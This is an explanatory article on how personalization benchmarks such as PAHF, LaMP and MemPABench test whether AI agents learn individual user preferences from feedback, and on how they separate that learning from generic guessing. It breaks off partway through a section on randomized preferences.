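# How Personalization Benchmarks Test Whether Agents Learn User Preferences from Feedback

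## What does it mean for an agent to learn a user's preferences?

A personalization benchmark tests whether an AI system adapts what it does to a particular user. The system starts without knowing each user's preferences, gathers evidence about them, and is then scored on how often it acts as that user wanted. Increasingly, the systems tested are agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that take actions such as fetching an object or buying a product. A persistent difficulty with these tests is that an agent can please a user without having learned anything about them.

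*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a household robot, "Bring me my favourite drink", when a Coke and a Sprite are in reach. Suppose the robot correctly brings the Coke. There are at least four possible explanations. The user may have written "favourite drink: Coke" into the robot's instructions. The robot may have had an interaction history, a record of the user's past conversations or behaviour, in which Coke came up often. It may have brought a Sprite last week, been told this was wrong, and saved a note. Or it may have had no information about this user and picked Coke because most people would.

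Only the robot that took the correction has learned from feedback, which is anything a user says or does in response to the agent that gives evidence about the user's preferences. A robot that asked which drink to bring and remembered the answer would also count. A written instruction tests whether an agent does as it is told, and a history tests whether it can find the relevant passage in evidence it had no part in producing. Both are worth testing, but in both cases someone else has already gathered the information. Guessing is a bigger problem because the agent can score just as well without any information about the user. If 70% of test users like Coke, an agent that brings everyone a Coke scores 70%, and so might an agent that learns from every correction but later forgets a third of them.

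Such a guess relies on a generic prior, which is what a model expects people in general, or people of a certain type, to prefer before it has evidence about the user. Language models have strong generic priors. Without special training, they often act as if everyone wants the cheapest option (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*).

### Preferences, memory and invented users

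In these tests, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, and it may depend on circumstances (coffee as a rule, tea when sleepy). *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), divides preferences into explicit ones, which the user states, and implicit ones, which the agent has to infer from behaviour or context. It also separates data that exist before a task begins from data that arise during the task. This second distinction is close to the one between reading a history and learning from feedback, but the two don't match exactly. Feedback is data that the agent's own question or action drew out, so a correction the user made yesterday is still feedback even though it existed before today's task began.

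Memory is whatever carries a user's corrections from one conversation to the next. It is often a store of short notes in ordinary language that the agent searches before it acts.

Most users in these tests are invented. A persona is a written description or set of rules that defines an invented user. A simulated user is a program, often a language model with a persona in its instructions, that answers and corrects the agent in place of a person. Balog and Zhai (2023), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, describe the general problem as building a program that, given a task, a system and some information about a user, produces the actions this user would take. A major advantage of inventing users is that the experimenter knows the right answer, having written it.

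### A hidden preference and an estimate of it

Liang and colleagues set the problem out in symbols that fit most tests of this kind. In round $t$ the user has a true state of preference, $M_t^*$, which the agent cannot see. The agent receives an instruction $I_t$ ("bring my favourite drink") and an observation $O_t$ (a Coke and a Sprite). It also holds an estimate of the user's preferences, $\hat{M}_t$, in its memory. From these it chooses an action $a_t$. If $a_t^*$ is the action that the true preferences make best, the error in that round is

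$$L_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_t = a_t^* \\ 1 & \text{if } a_t \neq a_t^* \end{cases}$$

and the agent should keep the sum of these errors as small as it can.

The error does not include the estimate $\hat{M}_t$, so a robot that brings the Coke gets a zero whether its estimate is excellent or it has none. An agent learns when feedback changes $\hat{M}_t$ and later errors fall as a result. The estimate can be wrong because it is blank, as with a new user, or because the user's preferences have changed since the agent learned them, which is called preference drift. An agent can notice that an estimate is blank and ask the user, but if it is confident in an outdated estimate, it sees no reason to ask and tends to discover the change by making a mistake.

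A flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the estimate. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals the right one. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) represents the user as a list $\theta$ of four weights, one per feature, each taken from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The user multiplies each feature of a flight by its weight, adds up the results, and takes the flight with the highest total. Five possible values for each of four weights give 625 possible users. Qiu and colleagues use 624, presumably because they leave out the user whose weights are all zero,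 who has no preferences to learn.

An ideal learner starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{all choices so far}) \propto P(\text{latest choice} \mid \theta) \times P(\theta \mid \text{earlier choices})$$

Because these users never choose by accident, each choice rules out every $\theta$ that would have led to a different one. One of the sample rounds offers a ten-hour flight with two stops for $100, a non-stop flight of under four and a half hours for $750, and a seven-hour flight with one stop for $370. A user who takes the non-stop flight cannot care only about saving money. But the choice fits both a user who wants short flights and a user who wants expensive ones, and in the next sample round the shortest flight is again the most expensive. The ideal learner has to consider both possibilities until a later choice rules one out. Even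 with perfect use of the evidence, it is right only 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

The language models did much worse. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, had an accuracy of 37% after both the first and fifth rounds, when random guessing would give 33%, and thirty rounds helped no more than five. After five rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini reached 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51%, while human volunteers, tested on 48 of the users, reached 47%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are a poor guide to current agents, but Gemma's unchanging accuracy still shows what a failure to learn looks like. Inferring preferences was not the only weakness. Gemma's recommendations barely improved when the researchers gave it the ideal learner's estimate in words, so having the right information about a user and acting on it are separate abilities. Training on the ideal learner's guesses, including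 its early mistakes, raised Gemma's accuracy to 76%.

This set-up is artificial in that users who want long flights are as common as users who want short ones, and users who prefer high prices are as common as users who prefer low ones. A generic prior about what travellers want therefore doesn't help an agent on average, though it would help a great deal with real travellers.

Even here, correct answers do not prove that a model has correctly estimated the user's preferences. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that different beliefs about a user can lead to the same recommendation, so they looked for the estimate inside the trained models. They found it in part, more clearly in a model trained to imitate the ideal learner than in one trained on the users' actual choices. Nearly all benchmarks judge only the agent's actions.

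The formal picture also assumes that $M_t^*$ exists. It does for invented users, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that real people often answer without any settled preference, or make one up on the spot. Their argument draws on sixty years of behavioural research. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

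### Why guessing works as well as it does

Part of the reason is how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a person prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ at $\sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The formula has no term for the person choosing. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) explains that if one user wants a formal reply and another a casual one, the two replies end up with about the same score and the model serves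 neither user. When the split is uneven, the model learns the majority's preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, and the model learns to be direct.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data, training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule under which an option does well if it wins a large share of its match-ups against the others. The result is closer to the winner of an election than to the model for the "average user" that people often describe, because comparisons do not record how much each user cares. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the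 Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for low-income students. As an invented illustration, if 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit by seeing the information and 20% each gain 10, showing it is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units per user. The chatbot still learns to leave it out, because showing it loses 80% of the comparisons.

The obvious remedy is to learn a separate reward for each person, but each personal model then has only that person's judgments to learn from, instead of the pooled judgments of all users. Each comparison also takes the person time, because they have to read two responses. The experiments in *One Adapts to Any* (2026) therefore allow 100 or 150 comparisons for each user in training and 50 for each new user, on a dataset of summaries. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used as few as 12 from each new user, on a dataset of real people's choices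 between chatbot replies. A single pooled model predicted 78.1% of the new users' choices there, and the best personalized method predicted 81.0%, with results varying by two or three points between runs. People mostly agree on material like this, so knowing the individual improves predictions little, and a test built from it would hardly distinguish an agent that has learned a user's preferences from one that guesses what most people would choose.

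### From stereotypes to agents that learn while working

In the 1970s, computer scientists deliberately relied on generic priors. Grundy, a program that recommended novels, sorted its users by stereotype. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, Rich (1979) defended this method as a way to model a person from very little information. Rich granted that the stereotypes were imperfect, but experiments with Grundy showed that they helped. In *Users are individuals*, Rich (1983) argued that people often differ too much for one model of a typical user to suffice. Later recommender systems modeled individual users from data, for instance by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from those of people with similar records.

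*From Ranked Lists to Carousels* (2022) dates the introduction of simulated users in recommender research to the 2000s. Researchers adopted them to make tests repeatable. Balog and Zhai observe that a real person who has done a task once is no longer the same test subject, whereas a program can start in the same state with every system and costs little to run. Early simulated users could be very crude. Balog and Zhai describe a 2011 movie study with "yes-men" who accepted every recommendation, "trend-followers" who chose the films with the highest overall ratings, and users who picked at random. Any recommendation succeeds with a yes-man, and a generic guess is correct for a trend-follower, so what a test can detect depends heavily on its users. Simulated users are not always meant to be realistic, however. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) points out that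 modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and that users designed as extreme cases can still expose how a system behaves.

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), short for Language Model Personalization, is the early landmark for language models. It built seven tasks from people's real past output, including predicting the star rating a reviewer gave a product and writing the subject line an author gave an email. Each user had a profile of earlier inputs and outputs, such as old emails with their subject lines. A search step picked items from the profile and added them to the model's input. Adding these items raised scores by an average of 23.5% for a model trained further on the tasks and 12.2% for a model without that training.

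LaMP's email task suggests that only part of this gain came from information about the user. The task scores a generated subject line from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the real one. The trained model scored 0.379 with no added material, 0.473 with a random item from anybody's profile, 0.486 with a random item from the user's own profile, and 0.586 with the best match from the user's own profile. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from seeing any email and its subject line, presumably because the example showed the model what subject lines in that collection look like. In every LaMP task, the model gets a finished record and one attempt, and no user responds to what it does.

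*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), the source of Qiu and colleagues' flight task, had already described a booking agent that updates its estimate of the traveller's preferences with every request, so that it can later choose well among flights nobody has given it instructions about. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Kaur, Dammu and colleagues, 2025) traces the shift from fixed profiles to agents that adapt over many sessions, but finds that most evaluations still use static datasets and one-off scores, which cannot measure adaptation. It instead tests agents on a shopping task in which simulated users return for a second visit. The agents carried over feedback from the first visit, but sometimes applied it too rigidly after the user's needs had changed.

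## How is a benchmark of learning from feedback built?

The benchmark suite that Liang and colleagues published in February 2026 has most of the parts that a test of learning from feedback needs. It is known as PAHF, after the agent they built, Personalized Agents from Human Feedback. It covers household chores and online shopping. In both domains, the agent starts with no knowledge of its users and works through a series of small tasks while simulated users answer its questions or correct its mistakes. The users' preferences then change, and the agent has to learn them again.

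Both domains consist entirely of text. The household robot reads a description of a scene and picks one of four lettered actions, such as opening the top drawer and putting the Pepsi in it. The shopping agent picks one of three products or declines to buy. Neither task requires handling physical objects, so nearly all of the difficulty is in choosing what this user wants.

### The household tasks

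Liang and colleagues created 40 personas for the household domain. Each has preferences in nine categories: drinks, snacks, storage, location, temperature, environmental approach, health, social context and time of day. Each also has a usual preference and a set of exceptions. Alex, for example, usually wants black coffee, but wants herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. Other exceptions depend on the user's mood, a goal such as healthy eating, a social occasion or the weather. An agent that has noted only that Alex likes coffee will fail whenever an exception applies.

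Liang and colleagues gave their personas preferences that common sense would not predict, so that guessing would often fail. For example, most people would guess that a drowsy person wants coffee, but a persona named Alex believes that rest is the cure for fatigue.

Each scene contains the object the user wants and some related objects as distractors. It comes with a request that leaves out what the agent needs to know, a label for the condition that applies (such as "drowsy"), and the right answer, found by applying the persona's rules to that condition. In one published example, the robot can see a herbal tea, a coffee, an iced tea and some rice cakes, and a user called Avery asks for a favourite drink. Any agent can rule out the rice cakes, and a random guess among the three drinks is right a third of the time. An agent that remembers Avery's tastes should be right every time. Other requests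 ask the agent to put things away, and it may have to choose both the right object and the right place.

Each user appears in 30 scenes per phase, or about three per category if the scenes are evenly spread. The agent therefore has few scenes in which to see any one exception, although it goes through the learning scenes several times.

### The shopping tasks

The shopping domain has 20 users and ten kinds of product, from headphones to refrigerators. Three features describe each product. For a television, they are the operating system, panel technology and type of base. For a laptop, they are the form factor, type of charger and webcam position. None of the features is price, so the common assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option doesn't help an agent predict what a user wants.

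For each feature, a user has preferred, acceptable and disliked values. The user will accept a product only if all three of its features have preferred or acceptable values. If the user would accept none of the three products, the right answer is to buy nothing.

This rule makes it possible to build near-misses, products that combine features the user likes very much with one that rules them out. Without near-misses, an agent could do well with a rough idea of the user's tastes. If the wrong televisions were wrong in every respect, knowing the user's favourite panel would be enough to find the right one. A near-miss has the favourite panel too, so the agent has to check every feature. Liang and colleagues wanted the shopping tasks to be hard in this way, and their agent got 41.3% of them right, compared with 70.5% of the household tasks in the first test.

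The agent also has to learn 30 sets of preferences per user, covering three features for each of ten kinds of product. Each user appears in only 45 tasks per phase, so the agent can ask at most 45 questions about those sets in one pass through the tasks, and most sets contain more than one acceptable value.

### Who plays the user

In the household domain, a language model with the persona in its instructions plays the user. It briefly answers questions the agent asks before acting (pre-action feedback) and comments on the result afterwards (post-action feedback). For example, when a robot brought coffee to a simulated user named Avery, the user replied that it was not their favourite drink and asked for the herbal tea.

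In the shopping domain, two components play the user. Before the purchase, a language model answers the agent's questions, discussing only the feature the agent asked about. After the purchase, a program with fixed rules compares the product with the user's preferences to judge whether the choice was right. If it was wrong, the program names the feature that ruled the product out and adds little else.

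The hybrid has an advantage where accuracy matters most, because a program applies the same rule every time. A language model playing a shopper might overlook a disliked charger or complain about an acceptable one, teaching the agent something false. In the household domain, the persona's rules also determine the right answer, so a confused simulated user can mislead the agent without changing which answer counts as correct. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent does little to handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback, and they repeated some of the tests with other language models playing the user.

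### Learning, testing and learning again

The test has four phases.

| Phase | Tasks | User's preferences | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | First set, several passes | Original | Yes |
| 2. Test | Second set | Original | No |
| 3. Relearning | First set again, several passes | Changed | Yes |
| 4. Test | Second set again | Changed | No |

Each phase has 1,200 tasks in the household domain (40 users with 30 tasks each) and 900 in the shopping domain (20 users with 45 each).

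The agent starts the first phase with an empty memory, which fills as users answer its questions and correct its mistakes. It repeats the same tasks several times, so the researchers can plot how quickly its errors fall. Good results in this phase are not enough to show that the agent has learned users' preferences, because it might have learned only the answers to these particular tasks, or it might be asking the user every time and forgetting the answer.

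The second phase addresses the second possibility by removing feedback. The agent can no longer ask, so it has to rely on what it has stored. The phase only partly addresses the first possibility. The requests and scenes are new, but in the published example the differences are small. Avery words the request differently, and an "iced beverage" replaces the iced tea. An agent needs some ability to generalize to pass such a test, but not much. Removing feedback also means the test cannot reward an agent for recognizing that it doesn't know and ought to ask.

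Before the third phase, the researchers replace every persona with a changed version. In the household domain, they reverse the user's beliefs. Alex now thinks a drowsy person needs stimulation and wants an energy drink, and a user who kept things on high shelves for hygiene now wants them on low shelves for easy access. In the shopping domain, the researchers randomly reshuffle the values of each feature, so the user may now dislike a panel they used to prefer.

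The scenes and requests stay the same when the user's preferences change. If the scenes changed too, a drop in the score might only mean that the new scenes were harder. Reusing them also tests whether the agent relies on what it has learned about the user. An agent that responds only to the scene and request gives the same answer both times, so it can be right at most once wherever the right answer has changed.

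The third phase is also harder than the first in one respect, because the agent starts with outdated notes instead of none. It brings Avery the herbal tea without asking and learns of the change only when Avery complains. The fourth phase tests the revised notes without feedback, as the second phase did with the original notes.

The two ways of changing preferences have side effects that complicate comparisons between the second and fourth phases. Reversing an unusual preference can produce an ordinary one that is easier to guess. For a drowsy person, for example, an energy drink is a much easier guess than herbal tea. In the household domain, an agent with no memory scored higher after the change than before it.

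In the shopping domain, the reshuffling may make "buy nothing" the right answer more often. Suppose that a user accepts half the possible values of each feature and that the reshuffling leaves the products with no particular relation to the new preferences. Each product then passes with probability $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$, and all three fail with probability $(7/8)^3$, or about 67%. An agent that never bought anything would be right about two-thirds of the time. These numbers are invented, but a similar effect could explain why Liang and colleagues' agent scored 41.3% in the second phase and 70.3% in the fourth, even though the fourth was supposed to be harder because the agent had to replace old beliefs. Interpreting the shopping scores therefore depends a good deal on how often the user should buy nothing.

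### One shopping task, step by step

In an invented task that follows the benchmark's rules, a user called Priya asks for help buying a television that suits her preferences. She prefers an OLED panel and accepts QD-OLED. She prefers the webOS operating system and accepts Roku TV, but dislikes Fire TV. She prefers a central stand and accepts two feet, but dislikes wall mounts. The agent doesn't know any of these preferences and sees the following options.

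| Option | Operating system | Panel | Base | Would Priya accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | webOS | OLED | Wall mount | No, because of the wall mount |
| B | Fire TV | OLED | Central stand | No, because of Fire TV |
| C | Roku TV | QD-OLED | Two feet | Yes |
| D | Buy nothing | | | |

The agent can't see the last column. A and B are near-misses, each with two of Priya's favourite features. C has none of her favourites, but it is the right answer because she finds everything about it acceptable.

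The agent first searches its memory for the notes about Priya closest in meaning to the request and the products. It has none on the first pass, so it uses its one question to ask which panel she prefers. The language model that plays Priya answers "OLED" and doesn't mention stands or operating systems. Two options fit that answer, and the agent buys A. The program that judges purchases rejects A and gives the wall mount as the reason.

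The agent now has an answer and a correction to store. A language model checks whether each piece of feedback contains personal information and discards it if not. It then condenses what remains into a note and looks for the most similar note already in memory. If the two are similar enough, the agent merges them. Otherwise, it adds the new note separately. Merging limits the number of notes but can alter their content. In one of the published household examples, Avery answers only that the favourite drink is herbal tea, but the agent's later summary calls it Avery's favourite morning drink, possibly because the agent had combined two notes.

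On the second pass, the agent retrieves its notes and rules out A. It asks about the base, learns that Priya prefers a central stand, and buys B, which matches all the preferences it has found so far. The program rejects B because it has Fire TV. On the third pass, only C and "buy nothing" remain. Priya has never mentioned Roku TV, QD-OLED or a base with two feet to the agent, and one question cannot cover all three.

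The agent may well buy nothing, because C lacks both the panel and the stand that Priya said she preferred. One of the sample dialogues in the agent's instructions encourages this reasoning. In it, a user called Emma says she prefers headphones with a radio transmitter. None of the three products has one, and the agent correctly buys nothing without finding out whether she would accept Bluetooth. The same inference is wrong in Priya's case, because a preferred value is not always the only acceptable one.

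If the agent buys C instead, it could infer from the verdict that all three features are acceptable. But it writes its notes from the words of the feedback, and a bare confirmation contains no personal information for the filter to keep. The agent may therefore learn less from a correct purchase than from a mistake. In the test phase, Priya will ask for a television again, and the agent will have to choose from a different selection using whatever notes it has.

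### Three measures of success

Liang and colleagues report three measures. The success rate is the share of tasks the agent got right. For $N$ tasks,

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is one minus the average of the error $L_t$ from the formal description of the problem. It gives no credit for near-misses, so buying the television with the wrong base counts the same as buying the worst one in the shop.

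Feedback frequency is the share of tasks in which the user had to give any feedback at all, before or after the action:

$$\text{FF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the user gave feedback of either kind in task $i$ and 0 if not. Suppose an agent asks a question in four out of ten tasks and receives a correction in three, and one task has both. The user gave feedback in six tasks, so the feedback frequency is 0.6. The task with both counts once, even though it took up more of the user's time. A low figure is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent may stop asking when it has learned the answers or when it wrongly believes that it has. It makes sense only next to the success rate.

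The third measure, average cumulative personalization error, describes how much the user has to put up with while the agent learns. If $\text{PE}_s$ is the share of tasks the agent got wrong in iteration $s$, the measure after $t$ iterations is

$$\text{ACPE}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} \text{PE}_s$$

An agent with error rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 has running averages of 0.6, then $(0.6+0.4)/2 = 0.5$, then $(0.6+0.4+0.2)/3 = 0.4$. The final average is twice the final error rate because it includes the earlier mistakes. An agent that was wrong 30% of the time throughout would end with a better average, 0.3, despite having learned nothing. Agents that do well from the start score better on this measure, and a user would appreciate that early accuracy, but only the separate error rates can show whether an agent improved.

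### What the agent knows in advance

The agent knows nothing about its users at the start, but its instructions in the shopping domain give the full purchase rule. It should buy a product only if every listed feature matches the user's preferred or acceptable values, and otherwise buy nothing. The agent therefore does not have to discover that one unacceptable feature rules out a product, or work out how much a user would give up on one feature to gain on another. In that respect the task is simpler than Qiu and colleagues' flight booking task, where the agent had to infer such trade-offs.

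In the household domain, the instructions state that one of the four actions is correct. The agent can therefore reach the right answer by elimination, and never has to tell a user that nothing suitable is available. The instructions also list the kinds of request that call for a question, including any that contain words like "favourite", "best" or "my". When an agent with an empty memory asks Avery about drinks, it is following this instruction, so the question is weak evidence that the agent noticed it didn't know Avery's preferences.

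The agent may ask at most one question per task in both domains. Liang and colleagues chose this limit because real users find questions tiresome, and they note that it makes the shopping tasks in particular harder, since a product has several features to ask about. The limit is a crude model of users' annoyance. The success rate includes no penalty for asking the one permitted question, and the limit is the same for every product, whereas a real shopper might happily answer three questions about a refrigerator and resent one about a snack.

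Simulated users can also make a change of preference very easy to detect. In the published examples from the third phase, Avery responds to the herbal tea by explaining that the old preference has changed and coffee is now the favourite. The agent's software checks for phrases such as "but now" and "no longer like". If a real person left the tea on the table without comment, the agent would have to work out whether their tastes had changed or they just weren't thirsty.

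### The same tasks under different rules

Scores on these tasks depend heavily on the experimental set-up. In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused both domains to test a small program, separate from the language model, that learns how the model should behave with each user. For every task, the program chooses one of 180 combinations of ways to use memory, gather information and respond. The researchers used 20 personas with 30 rounds each, 24 for learning and six for testing, and reported results for preferences that did not change.

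Jin and colleagues also score agents differently. In the household domain, the right object earns 0.6 and the right location 0.4, so a robot that puts the right cup on the wrong shelf gets more than half the credit. In the shopping domain, an acceptable product earns 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 depends on how well its features match. The penalty is 0.08 for asking a question and about twice that, 0.15, for needing a correction. Unlike a fixed limit, these penalties let the agent decide whether a question is useful enough to justify the penalty.

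Which agent did best depended on the measure. In the household domain, a version of the program that started without any stated preferences from the user earned the highest average reward, 0.647. The full version, which started with them, earned 0.621 but succeeded at more tasks, 7.8% against 5.2%. In the shopping domain, the full version's success rate was 13.3%. These rates are far below the 70.5% and 41.3% that Liang and colleagues' agent reached in its first test, but the two teams gave their agents different choices and amounts of practice, so the gap does not show that either method is better.

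Other features of PAHF are harder to change without building a new benchmark. Its scenes are independent, so a robot that put the cups on the wrong shelf yesterday finds them back in their original place today. User preferences also change all at once. In the household domain every belief flips, so an agent that erased its whole memory after the first surprising complaint would lose almost nothing useful.

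*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents MemPABench, a test of personal assistants. Each of its four simulated users works with the assistant over 99 sessions that cover four months of the user's life. The assistant's actions change the records used in later tasks. The user also remembers earlier sessions, and may be less patient the third time the assistant makes the same mistake. Each user has 28 preferences about how the assistant should behave, and only five of them change, each in a separate event. An assistant that erased its memory after one of these events would lose what it had learned about the other 27.

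When each agent shapes its own history, no two agents face quite the same test, so it is harder to tell why one did better. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by writing the five events in advance and replaying them identically for every agent. They also test each preference on a separate copy of the agent's memory and the user's world, so one test question cannot affect the next.

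## How can a benchmark tell learning from a generic guess?

Suppose an agent brings coffee to every user who asks for a favourite drink. If 60% of a benchmark's users like coffee best, the agent scores 60%. If users' favourites are split equally among coffee, tea, juice and water, it scores 25%. If every user dislikes coffee, it scores 0%. The agent learns nothing about any user in these benchmarks, and its score depends only on which users the designers chose.

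Interpreting a score requires knowing how well an agent could have done by guessing. Researchers can measure this by testing the agent with no information about the user, or they can choose users and tasks so that guesses usually fail, but every version of these controls has limitations.

### Taking away the agent's memory

The no-memory baseline is the same agent doing the same tasks without stored information about the user. The full agent's score minus the baseline's score is its gain over generic guessing. Liang and colleagues ran this comparison in both domains of PAHF, where picking one of the four options at random would be right 25% of the time.

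| Test | No memory | Full agent | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, original preferences | 32.3% | 70.5% | 38.2 points |
| Household, changed preferences | 44.8% | 68.8% | 24.0 points |
| Shopping, original preferences | 27.8% | 41.3% | 13.5 points |
| Shopping, changed preferences | 27.0% | 70.3% | 43.3 points |

The full agent's gain over guessing fell from 38.2 points to 24.0 after users' preferences changed, because guessing had become easier. Its household scores before and after the change were similar, so the scores alone would suggest that it had recovered almost completely.

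Guessing probably improved because the inverted preferences were more conventional. In one transcript, an agent with no notes about the user Avery brings coffee because it is "a commonly preferred drink", but Avery wants herbal tea. After the change Avery wants coffee, so the same guess would be right. This explanation is only an inference from the scores. The improvement was not limited to one model, since the household baseline also rose, from 32.7% to 44.8%, when Liang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1.

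A smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that an agent learned less, because a higher baseline leaves less to gain. As a rough correction, suppose that the agent knows the right answer in a share $k$ of the tasks and guesses in the rest, succeeding at the baseline rate $b$. Its score is then $s = k + (1-k)b$, and so

$$k = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

For the household tasks, $k$ is 56% before the change and 43% after it, so the agent does seem to have had less correct information after the change. But the formula assumes that an agent without the right answer guesses as well as an agent with no memory, and outdated notes can make it guess worse. Liang and colleagues also tested an agent that could ask questions but not learn from corrections. After the change, it got 35.7% of household tasks right, 9.1 points below the agent with no memory.

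The shopping scores show a different weakness. The full agent's score rose by 29 points while the baseline barely moved, but the agent may not have learned far more after the change. The baseline measures how well one particular agent guesses, and a better guess may have been available. After the reshuffling, that guess may have been to buy nothing every time. The agent with no memory doesn't seem to have done this. With GPT-4.1, its score fell from 24.6% to 14.9%, well below random choice, as one would expect if it kept buying products when it should have bought nothing. Some of the 43.3-point gain may therefore come from refusing more often rather than from knowing individual tastes.

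A stricter comparison uses the best available generic guess, such as the most common answer or the most popular product. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tested a recommender that works from written user profiles. It had to rank one item that a user had chosen against 99 that the user had never interacted with. A random order would score about 0.5. The recommender scored 0.542 in one version and 0.510 in another, so at best it seemed slightly better than chance. Ranking items by popularity, which treats all users alike, scored 0.697. A collaborative filtering method scored 0.806, so the users' records contained useful information about their preferences that the profile-based recommender had not captured.

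Generic guesses can also succeed on material that researchers chose because it is personal. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), one small reward model scored between 62% and 71% in the three subject areas without seeing a user profile. The paper attributes such above-chance results to partial overlap between personal and general preferences.

### Giving the agent someone else's history

Hiding a user's history can make a model perform worse for reasons unrelated to the user. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* with a task from LaMP, the early benchmark built from people's past writing. A small language model had to sort a news article into one of 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the same user. The researchers then varied this history.

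| History given to the model | Accuracy | Loss compared with the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and wording | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| None, in the model trained with histories | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

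Removing the history at test time lowered the original model's score by 4.8 points. However, that model had been trained only with histories, and a model trained from the start without them scored only 2.3 points below the original model with histories. About half of the apparent benefit of the history came from testing the original model in a condition it hadn't been trained for.

A common alternative is to swap in another user's history, so that the model still gets a history and only its owner changes. A random user's articles lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. This drop is not strong evidence of personalization, because the model did much worse with the random history than with no history. The random user's articles were usually about other subjects, which misled the model. Category labels without any article text reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random one.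 When Romanova and colleagues built a false history from other people's articles, matching the real one in category and wording, almost the whole gap disappeared.

The model had therefore learned mainly which subjects the user's articles covered. That a writer covers politics is information about that writer, but another political writer's articles provide it about as well. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar control, replacing a user's records with other people's records that match in content and in relevance to the request.

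Romanova and colleagues also found that the result depended on whether the user was in the training data. For users who were, providing their own history scored 3.2 points higher than providing a similar user's. For new users the advantage was 0.65 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.1 to 2.2, so there may have been none. The model was small and was given only six articles per user, and LaMP has since retired the news task, so these results are weak evidence of how much a current agent would gain from a long history. They do show that a measured "personalization effect" can vary from about one point to ten depending on the comparison.

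None of the four kinds of agent that Liang and colleagues compared had the wrong user's notes. A useful test would be to give the household agent Alex's notes while it serves Avery. If they raised its score, the agent would be learning something about the benchmark, perhaps that its users have strange tastes, and a comparison with the no-memory baseline would not separate this from knowledge of Avery.

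### Users with unpredictable preferences

Idiosyncratic preferences are meant to be hard to guess from common sense, and this seems to have worked for PAHF's original household preferences. The baseline of 32.3% is close to the one in three that an agent would get by ruling out one option, such as the rice cakes, and picking at random among the other three.

Guessing can still help an agent when the obvious guess is wrong. In the benchmark where nobody likes coffee, one of the other three drinks must be the favourite of at least a third of the users, so an agent that always brought that drink would score 33% or more. Unusual preferences also form a pattern. If drowsy users never want coffee, an agent can rule it out before learning anything about the user. When the choice is between coffee and two other drinks, this raises the chance of a correct random guess from one in three to one in two.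 PAHF keeps each user's notes separate, so its agent could not have discovered this pattern by comparing users, but a developer who tuned an agent on the benchmark could.

Random preferences avoid the problem because they are not reliably conventional or unconventional. *APM* (Arbitrary Preference Mapping; Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) uses them to test whether language models adapt their style to a user. Each simulated user has a trait, such as enthusiasm, that shows in their writing. A hidden, randomly drawn table links each trait to a preference about replies. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive replies in one run and replies that avoid persuasion in another.

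Suppose an LLM judge, a language model used to score responses, gives a reply the score $J$ for persuasiveness. The reward is $+J$ if the user wants persuasion and $-J$ if the user wants to avoid it. A model that knows nothing about the user writes the same reply in both cases, and since both are equally likely, its expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+J) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-J) = 0$$

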